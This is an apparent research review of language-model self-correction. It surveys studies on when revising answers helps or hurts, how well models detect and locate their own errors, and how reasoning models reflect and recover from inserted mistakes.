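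Stronger models may also fix a smaller share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its mistakes, while one with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. None of these experiments includes a model released since mid-2026. If newer models start from higher accuracy on the same tests, review will help only if it turns an even smaller share of their correct answers into wrong ones. That limit would be less strict on harder tests, where the models would have more errors to fix.

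*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* shows that a model can fix many of its wrong answers and still gain little if its accuracy is already high. Tie and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise answers with Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to test its answer, answers them, and then revises. On HotpotQA, the model fixed 52.1% of its wrong answers and broke only 6.7% of its right ones. At those rates, fixes and new errors break even when 88.6% of first answers are correct. Claude's first answers were 88.3% correct, so revising them would gain almost nothing. On AQUA, a set of algebra problems, the break-even accuracy was 81.8%, and Claude started at 81.3%. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, Claude started at only 32.3%, and the same calculation predicts a gain of about 19 points.

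### Tasks with answers that a model can check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks where revision seemed likely to work. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model receives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and has to set every variable so that all the clauses hold. As with graph colouring, a solution is much easier to check than to find, because checking only means going through the list. The review prompt told the model to check each clause this way.

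All five models improved on the 234 problems:

| Model | First answer | After revision | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 76 of 153 | 5 of 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 53 of 92 | 1 of 142 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 42 of 57 | 0 of 177 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 34 of 50 | 1 of 184 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 7 of 7 | 0 of 227 |

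The first prompt asked for an assignment that satisfied every clause but, unlike the review prompt, didn't tell the model to check the clauses one by one. A better first prompt might therefore have produced some of the same gain. The difference between the prompts is a weaker explanation for why all 177 of Claude Haiku's correct first answers were still correct after the review. If the model had ignored its first answers and solved every problem again with 94% accuracy, it would probably have got some of those 177 wrong. That it got none wrong suggests it was checking its first answers.

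On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after it reviewed its answers, but the gain was not statistically significant. It fixed 22 of its 178 wrong answers but changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones, so its revisions resembled fresh guesses more than corrections.

Stav and colleagues also studied 23 kinds of puzzle in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each kind on how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. On average, revision improved accuracy more on puzzles that were easier to check (correlation 0.65) and on those that needed more reasoning (0.54). Accuracy rose 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, where the solver combines clues to work out which features belong together, and fell 4.3 points on film recommendations. Zebra puzzles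 scored 97 out of 100 for reasoning but only 36 for ease of checking, so ease of checking can't explain all of the gains.

Some of these improvements may come from the weak first prompts that Huang and colleagues warned about. For the puzzles with free-form answers, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and asked for an exact short answer, while the revision prompt invited it to write out its reasoning. Stav and colleagues made sure that the later prompts contained no new facts about the task, but they didn't test a first prompt that asked for the same reasoning. Asking for it could make a large difference for models that don't already reason at length before answering.

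Models can fail to improve their answers even when those answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, so anyone can check a solution in seconds. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that with Self-Refine, GPT-4o corrected wrong answers on 10.2% of the puzzles but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 14.3%, and ended with 29.6% accuracy. It evidently didn't check its solutions reliably. The reasoning model o3-mini corrected 8.2% and spoiled 5.1%, and ended with 89.8% accuracy.

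Revision can also make answers worse in tasks with no single right answer. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Stav and colleagues let models reconsider their clues before giving them. Claude Haiku changed 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A preview of Gemini 3 Pro changed 38.4%, and its average rose from 1.89 to 2.07. Stav and colleagues suggest treating a very high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs changing.

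### Gains over a weak baseline

CorrectBench, a benchmark by Tie and colleagues, compares several revision methods on seven datasets and averages the results over a range of models. Self-Refine improved scores by 22.1 points on GPQA, 8.2 on AQUA, 6.7 on MATH and 5.3 on GSM8K. It gained 1.1 points on CommonSenseQA, where Huang and colleagues had seen GPT-3.5's score fall sharply.

The GPQA gain is the least convincing. Its questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but first answers averaged only 18.6%. Scores below chance suggest that many first answers were unreadable or that the prompt was poor, and revision could have fixed either problem without improving the scientific reasoning. On GSM8K, a single call asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 92.0%, slightly more than Self-Refine's 91.7%.

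Weak prompts don't explain all the gains in the benchmark. On MATH and AQUA, the step-by-step prompt did slightly worse than the plain one, yet Self-Refine beat both. Where Tie and colleagues measured token use, the methods that improved accuracy on MATH also used more tokens. In a separate test on 150 problems, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 68.5% to 75.0% and increased average token use from 791 to 2,019.

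Results also depend on the correction method. Reflexion without outside tools lost 18.8 points on GSM8K and 16.1 on CommonSenseQA, which Tie and colleagues attribute to weaker models getting stuck on wrong answers. However, its results on MATH varied from 10.1 points below the baseline in the main comparison to 4.3 points above it in the test on 150 problems. The main comparison used only about 100 questions per dataset, so small differences between methods mean little.

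DeepSeek-V3's results changed very little when it revised its answers. Tie and colleagues, who class it as a reasoning model because its training drew on one, think it already corrects many mistakes while writing its first answer.

### Choosing which answers to revise

If revision fixes some answers and breaks others, a program could try to predict which answers will improve and revise only those. Zhang trained small statistical models, called gates, to make this choice from the first answer alone. Their inputs included the probabilities the language model assigned to its tokens, the answer's length and whether it had the right format. The gate runs before the language model is called again, so skipping a revision also saves the computation needed to generate it.

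| Model and test | Keep every first answer | Revise every answer | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate made a harmful procedure useful for Qwen 2.5 7B, allowing 276 fixes and 106 new errors. For Llama 3.1 70B, a perfect gate would have allowed all 122 fixes and none of the 159 new errors, giving an accuracy of 93.1%. The real gate achieved a bit more than a third of that possible gain. On GSM8K, almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's improvement came from revision itself. With the gate for Qwen3-Coder, the entire gain was lost.

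Revising a low-confidence answer doesn't always help, because the model may get it wrong again. A gate therefore has to predict whether revision will help, not just whether the first answer is wrong. These two tasks are closer on yes-or-no questions, where switching a wrong answer always makes it right. This may be one reason gates did best on BoolQ.

Zhang also had a program choose whether to keep every first answer, revise every answer or use the gate for each model and test. It chose the gate in 24 of 28 cases on BoolQ and 11 of 28 on GSM8K. The chosen policy was still less accurate than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases. Compared with revising every answer, the chosen policies saved a median of 56.5% of the revision tokens on BoolQ, 30% on GSM8K and 2% on Corr2Cause.

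Asking the model how confident it is would avoid training a gate, but the question itself can lower accuracy. Liu and Meng found that a method of this kind stopped harmful revisions but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Zhang's gates instead estimate confidence from token probabilities, though training them requires questions with known answers. Zhang could not confirm that every gate was tested on questions left out of its training, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

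## Can a model recognise its own mistakes?

To correct a wrong answer deliberately, a model has to notice that the answer is wrong, find the faulty step and repair it. In the pencil problem, it would have to reject 59, trace the error to the step that subtracted 25, and subtract 75 instead. Researchers call these three abilities detection, localisation and correction, and a model can have one without the others. It can also fix an answer without noticing the mistake, by solving the problem again and happening to get it right.

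In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong answers when asked whether they were correct. When told in a separate prompt to check and correct them, it fixed 43, including at least 28 it had not flagged.

### Finding the faulty step

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence that models could repair errors they couldn't locate. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. People without special expertise marked the first mistake in solutions to four kinds of puzzle, agreeing almost perfectly, and a program marked it for the fifth. Five models were then asked to give the number of the first wrong step or state that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time,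 and PaLM 2 never exceeded 25%.

More careful checking didn't reliably help. On logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 40.7% when it judged the whole solution at once, 67.7% when it judged each step separately, and only 10.3% when it also wrote out its reasoning about each step. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, writing out its reasoning raised its score from 65.3% to 90.7%. Tyen and colleagues suspect that more checking creates more chances for a false alarm. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps would reject about 40% of sound ten-step solutions.

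To test repair separately, the researchers gave a program the true location of the first mistake in a solution. The program deleted everything from that step on, had PaLM 2 write a different step, and let the model continue from there. PaLM 2 got no explanation of what was wrong. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from randomly chosen steps.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
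|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

(Some solutions reached the right answer despite a mistake along the way, which is why the procedure could break right answers even with the true location.)

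Knowing where the mistake was clearly helped, but the paper's title overstates the result. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, so locating mistakes was only one of PaLM 2's bottlenecks. On four of the five puzzles, restarting from a random step produced about half as much gain as restarting from the mistake.

Newer models are much better at recognising mistakes, though locating an error is still harder than detecting one. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was the best of 29 checkers, scoring 89.7% at deciding whether a whole solution was correct and 70.6% at identifying the first wrong step. Each score averages a checker's accuracy on right and on wrong solutions, so approving everything would earn 50%. Weaker models came close to approving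 everything. GPT-4.1's scores on single steps imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound ones and caught about 14% of the faulty ones. The solutions came from a mixture of models, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well a model checks its own work.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate mistakes in students' work even when the prompt included the reference solution.

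One reason is that a mistake may only become visible in a later step. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem says "there are 25 to hand out" and then "84 − 25 = 59". The 25 could refer to pupils or pencils, so a checker reading from the top might accept the first line and reject the second, although the confusion began in the first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that checking each step only against what came before can't always expose such a problem as early as possible. Their method also checks whether each step properly supports the next, then works backwards to the likely source.

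### The same mistake under another label

Chat software labels each message in a conversation with a role, such as user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. These labels are part of the text the model reads. An experimenter can therefore put the same wrong statement in the user's message or in the model's own reply and see whether the model treats it differently.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this with 14 open non-reasoning models. The easiest questions were trivial, such as which letter comes after A, with C as the planted answer. The others were GSM8K problems with planted reasoning errors and harder maths problems with real errors from earlier model solutions. When the error was in the model's own reply, the model continued writing from there. In a third condition, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

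| Questions | Right final answer, error in user's message | Right final answer, error in model's reply | Same, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the shortfall a "blind spot" and measures it as the relative drop in accuracy when an error moves from the user's message to the model's reply. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% in its own reply has a blind spot of 75% (1 − 20/80). The average blind spot was 64.5%, which is different from the share of errors that models leave uncorrected. Adding "Wait" reduced the average by 89.3%.

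The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors, since they did so when the errors appeared to be someone else's. The word "Wait" hinted only that something might be wrong. But every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often the same word would make a model abandon a right answer.

Planted errors were also much easier to correct than natural ones. Tsui took errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They probably lacked the knowledge to correct some of the rest.

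Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Typical examples in ordinary instruction data contain no words such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%, mostly because it recovered from more errors in its own replies. On GSM8K problems, its success rate with these errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its success rate with errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also made the blind spot look smaller.

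In a further experiment, Tsui changed the model's internal state instead of its text. Tsui recorded the numbers inside Llama as it processed the same error under each label, and calculated the average difference between the two. Shifting the model's state towards the "user" side raised its recovery from errors in its own replies on GSM8K problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the state in this direction, so adding the word seems to work in another way.

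In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a clear request to check their work. They planted a wrong claim in the model's reasoning, kept 30 cases per test in which the model went on without correcting it, and then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a note marked "memory". In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

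This is a change in what the models pointed out, and final answers did not improve to match:

| Model and label on arithmetic problems | Rejected the wrong claim | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, own reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, repeated as memory | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, own reasoning only | 0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, repeated as memory | 86.7% | 56.7% |

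None of the differences in final answers was statistically significant. When asked to audit, the models usually recalculated and got the right answer without mentioning the error. Tsui's models got no such request when the error was in their own reply, which may explain part of the blind spot.

The label seems to matter. Labelling the claim as memory raised Qwen's rejection rate by 53.3 points, while repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning raised it by only 6.7. The word "memory" mattered as well as the message's role. When a message with the same role used a nonsense word instead, Qwen rejected the claim 30% of the time, slightly less than when the claim was just in brackets. The effect is also easy to reverse. In a separate test, telling Qwen to treat the memory as true raised the share of answers that adopted a wrong claim from 3.3% to 70%.

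Relabelling can make errors more visible to someone reading the output, which is useful when one model's reasoning feeds into another's. But Chen and colleagues already knew which claim was wrong. A program using this method on real answers would first have to find the suspicious claim.

### Splitting reasoning into separate thoughts

Models may find their own mistakes more easily if their reasoning has clear steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to write one thought at a time, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. If an answer was wrong, the model received its thoughts as a numbered list and had to identify the first faulty one. A program then removed that thought and everything after it, and the model continued from the remaining thoughts. In the comparison condition, the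 model received the same solution as continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage.

The part of the solution that the program kept was free of errors in 36% to 90% of cases with numbered thoughts, depending on the model, and in 17% to 67% with continuous text. The eight open models had between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally located errors more precisely. Models were also 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer from an error-free start as from one that still contained the mistake. Some of that difference may arise because models locate errors more easily on problems they find easier to solve.

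Two details make the localisation figures less certain. A model that always names its first thought as the mistake leaves no errors behind, but it also throws away all its work. Samanta and colleagues show that the larger models didn't do this and often picked exactly the right thought. But a panel of three Claude models decided which thought was "right", and all three agreed in 68% of cases.

These experiments used an oracle label to select the wrong answers. When the models had to judge their own answers, they flagged 75.7% of the wrong ones and accepted 74.9% of the right ones, over all rounds. They fixed 10.8% of initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of initially right ones. At those rates, self-correction raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below about 73%.

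The averages don't show how results changed from round to round. The models flagged a growing share of the wrong answers, but the share of right answers they accepted fell sharply. Samanta and colleagues describe this as a growing failure to recognise correct answers. It could also happen without any change in how a model judges, because only rejected answers are rewritten and checked again. Suppose a model has 100 right answers that it accepts 95% of the time and 100 that it accepts 50% of the time. The first check accepts 145 of the 200, or 72.5%. Of the 55 it rejects, 50 come from the second group. If the rewritten answers are also right and the acceptance rates stay the same, the next check accepts only about 54% of them. In either case, later rejections deserve less trust than the first, which is a good reason to limit the number of rounds.

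### When is checking easier than solving?

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation-verification gap, where an answer is easier to check than to produce. The first is computational and appears in problems such as graph colouring. The second involves taste, since people can recognise great writing that they couldn't produce. The third involves facts. Recognising a name is usually easier than recalling it, and a model that only has to answer yes or no has far fewer ways to be wrong.

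The size of the gap depends on what a check requires. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that some false claims are easy to detect because they break a rule of arithmetic, contradict cited evidence or violate a formal specification. If a claim can't be tested in ways like these, the checker may need the same knowledge as the solver. Even when such a test exists, the checker has to carry it out properly, which GPT-4o evidently didn't do on the Game of 24.

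Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions on 12 benchmarks covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning in everyday language. Checkers recognised right solutions more reliably on easier problems, but were not consistently better at catching wrong ones. Better solvers were also better checkers on problems of medium difficulty, though the checker's own ability made little difference on easy ones. A model that checks its answers to hard problems is therefore likely to reject some of the right ones, of which it has few.

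Davidson and colleagues studied how the gap arises for facts by training eight open models on invented ones, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and testing them throughout training. The models learned to judge statements about a fact before they could supply it themselves. When training moved on to other facts, they lost the ability to supply the old facts faster than the ability to judge statements about them. After the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The new training text did not include any statement that the old answer was now false.

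Commercial models showed a similar pattern with real facts. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for basketball games from around 2013 50% of the time. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The gap between recalling and judging was small for recent, widely reported facts, because the models could usually do both. It was also small for old lottery numbers, because the models could do neither. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap.

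These results are encouraging for self-checking, but the wrong scores came from the researchers, not the model. If GPT-5.4 rejected its own wrong scores just as well, retrying until it accepted an answer would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. If it accepted half of its own wrong scores, retrying would raise it to only 62%. The second case is plausible, because a model's own wrong answers are the ones it assigns the highest probability. In a test with music charts, models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

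### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to repair?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes that they do. Its "error depth hypothesis" is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as misreading the problem instead of slipping in arithmetic. The evidence comes from three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers detected | Wrong answers corrected | 95% confidence interval for corrections |
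|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% |

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and DeepSeek made only 30 errors. It corrected five of them, and correcting eight would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. It did correct eight when the prompt included its own guess at where the mistake was. The paper states that such hints lowered all three models' correction rates, but its figures show this only for the two weaker models, whose rates fell by about half.

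The evidence on types of error is weaker still. The models classified their own mistakes, which requires the ability in question. By their own labels, arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, 37% of Claude's and 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's figure can't be a share of all 30 of its errors, since six would be 20% and seven 23%, so some probably had no label. Although Claude had far fewer arithmetic slips than GPT-3.5, it corrected a slightly larger share of its errors.

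Another, simpler explanation is that the correction rate could be lower because the remaining errors are on harder problems. A model with 94% accuracy gets most of the easy problems right, so its errors come mainly from the hard ones. It could correct a smaller share of its errors even if it is better at correcting mistakes on any given problem. A fair test would compare how often different models correct errors on the same problems.

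Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that strong models' errors are harder to detect. Across their 15 models, checkers caught a much smaller share of the errors when stronger models wrote the solutions. That supports half of the hypothesis, but they didn't test whether the errors were harder to repair. On the satisfiability problems that Stav and colleagues used, however, the models that started with higher accuracy generally fixed a larger share of their errors. Checking clause by clause may have made even the strongest model's mistakes easy to find.

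## Do reasoning models correct themselves while they think?

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "Wait, let me check", and keep working before they reply. They do this without being asked, within a single response. On the pencil problem, a model might get 59, notice that each pupil receives 3 pencils, and finish with 9. It might also get 9 straight away and then confirm it four times. Both chains of thought look careful, but the extra work changes the answer only in the first case.

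### After the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, told these cases apart by having a language model go through each chain of thought and list every line that gave a possible final answer. A program then marked each candidate right or wrong. Everything after the first candidate counts as reflection, so comparing the first candidate with the final answer shows the effect of reflection.

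Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 responses from each of eight open reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These are the averages for five of the models:

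| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net share of first-answer errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |

The gains look less trivial in light of the last column. Qwen3-8B got 18.8% of its first answers wrong, so a gain of 3.5 points removes almost a fifth of its errors. The 2% figure understates how often models correct themselves, because it is a share of all reflections, and most reflections follow an answer that was already right. All eight models also ended with higher average accuracy than they started with, whereas many models lose accuracy when prompted to review a finished answer.

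But some of the apparent corrections may not be real. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the model seems to give a wrong answer and then fix it. People who checked 426 of the extracted candidates agreed with about 94% of them. The gains averaged about 6 points on OlympiadBench but 0.6 on AIME 2024. AIME answers are always whole numbers, so part of the OlympiadBench gain might come from models putting an answer into its proper form.

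Models didn't reflect most on the benchmarks where they made the most errors. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidate answers per response on MATH problems, where 97.4% of its final answers were right, and 3.7 on AIME 2025, where 70.8% were right.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also describes most reflection after an answer as shallow monitoring that rarely leads to real revision. Prompting models to reflect more thoroughly fixed 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had failed. But those cases were all known failures, so the result doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong.

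### What models learn from long reasoning

Training on long chains of thought makes models more accurate, which is puzzling if much of the extra length only confirms an answer. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues built six training sets from correct responses in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut the responses off after the first candidate answer for one set, after the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the number of questions fell from 6,754 in the set with the shortest responses to 3,405 in the set with the longest.

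Kang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each set. With responses written by Qwen3-8B, training on the longest version gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for 0.3. With responses from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers added 2.65 points and later reflection 1.15. They suggest that a response with several checks gives the model several ways to solve the same problem, though they didn't test this explanation directly.

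In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training responses that contained a wrong answer followed by a right one, from none to all. Models trained on more of these corrections were no more likely to correct a wrong answer of their own. Final accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no consistent trend.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, had a similar effect. It improved first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, but increased the contribution of reflection by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

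### Stopping the reflection early

If most reflection confirms the answer, a program could save tokens by cutting the reflection short. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and ended the reasoning at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second small model that read only the question and predicted whether reflection was likely to help. When it was, the program waited for the third candidate. This raised accuracy to 81.8% and saved 24.5% of the tokens.

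A 2.9-point loss in accuracy means about 19% more wrong answers. A more cautious setting saved 12% of the tokens and lost one point. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how else the tokens could be used.

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that needs no extra models. When a reflection only affirms earlier work, the model tends to give its first word, such as "Wait", a lower probability than it gives the first word of other reflections. Blocking "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold shortened responses from five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with almost no change in accuracy.

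### Corrections before the first answer

Counting changes after the first candidate answer misses any earlier correction. Suppose a model writes, "There are 25 pencils to give away. Wait, each pupil gets 3, so that's 75. 84 − 75 = 9." It has corrected a mistake, but its first candidate answer is 9, so Kang and colleagues' method records a right first answer and no correction. High first-answer accuracy, and the gains from training, may therefore depend partly on self-correction. However, the number of tokens before the first answer stayed about the same across the six training sets, which suggests that the models hadn't simply learned to check more before answering.

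*FoE* (2026) examines how models respond to errors before and after their first solution. While models were working towards that solution, 67.1% of their responses to an error were true corrections. In another 32.4%, the model appeared to correct the error but didn't, and in 0.5% it left the error alone. In later solutions, true corrections were no longer the most common response. So models seem more likely to correct an error before they reach a first solution than after.

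In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) also counted corrections anywhere in the reasoning. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses from 15 small models. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of reasoning models' responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of other models' responses. When GPT-4o found at least one failure in the reasoning, reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time on MATH problems, compared with 17.8% for the others. For such responses on LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, reasoning models did worse than the others, with 11.1% correct compared with 24.5%.

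These recovery rates need careful interpretation because GPT-4o's list of failures included reaching a right answer through wrong reasoning, which counts as a recovery by definition. Comparing repeated attempts at the same question is more informative. Over eight attempts at each of 250 problems, a small reasoning model was right 27 percentage points more often when its response contained a correction than when it didn't. For the non-reasoning version, the difference was 8 points. The advantage may shrink as models improve. In a family of models that read images, responses with a correction were 30 points more accurate at 2 billion parameters but only 5.9 points at 32 billion.

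d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, reached a more negative conclusion. They searched over a million responses for points where a model abandoned one strategy for another. Such shifts appeared in about 6.3% of responses and usually went with lower accuracy. But a change of strategy is much rarer than the correction of a single step, and it may be a sign that the problem is hard. Their models were also small ones to which they had given at most 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to models with much more training.

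### Recovering from inserted errors

Researchers can insert a mistake into the reasoning, as Tsui did, and let the model continue, so they don't have to search for natural corrections. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the original model finished the solution as if it had written the whole text.

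| Model | GSM8K, no inserted error | GSM8K, with error | MATH-500, no inserted error | MATH-500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |

Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely from errors, while QwQ's recovery depended on the style of the text. When a different model had written the opening and it contained an error, QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 24.0%, apparently because the unfamiliar style kept QwQ from starting its usual self-questioning.

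*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which nine open reasoning models were interrupted at five points in their reasoning. The inserted text included wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. The models usually recovered, especially if they were larger or the interruption came late. One reason is that the test included only problems that every model had already solved.

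Von Recum and colleagues link recovery to expressions of doubt, such as "Wait" or "let me check". These made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning, became much more frequent after a disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, doubt fell to about 7% of sentences and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other intervention. But on logic problems, adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the share of problems that a model solved in most of its attempts by one percentage point or less, compared with 7 to 21 points when it was added after the start of an unrelated chain of thought.

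Recovery also takes extra tokens. A wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer for eight of the models and almost five times as long for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Irrelevant Wikipedia text usually added more tokens than a wrong step did.

Models have more trouble recovering from a bad start. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted an unhelpful thought before the model had done any work of its own, and von Recum and colleagues describe the models as struggling to recover. Silver and colleagues also warn that inserted errors may be unusually easy to notice, because the model would have been unlikely to make them.

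### An internal critique mechanism

Models sometimes recover from an error without showing the correction in their reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started models' reasoning with an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6. On GSM8K problems, in 55% to 78% of cases, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its responses) carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in another 20.1%.

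The models could have remembered the answers, or ignored their reasoning and solved the problems again. Phan and colleagues therefore tried newly written problems, and in another test hid the question so that the models had only the faulty reasoning to work from. Silent recovery still occurred in both tests.

With a method like Tsui's, they then compared the numbers inside the models, called activations, in silent recoveries with those in ordinary correct responses. The average difference gave them a "critique vector". Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding the vector also helped models find mistakes in other solutions, though it sometimes made them reject correct ones.

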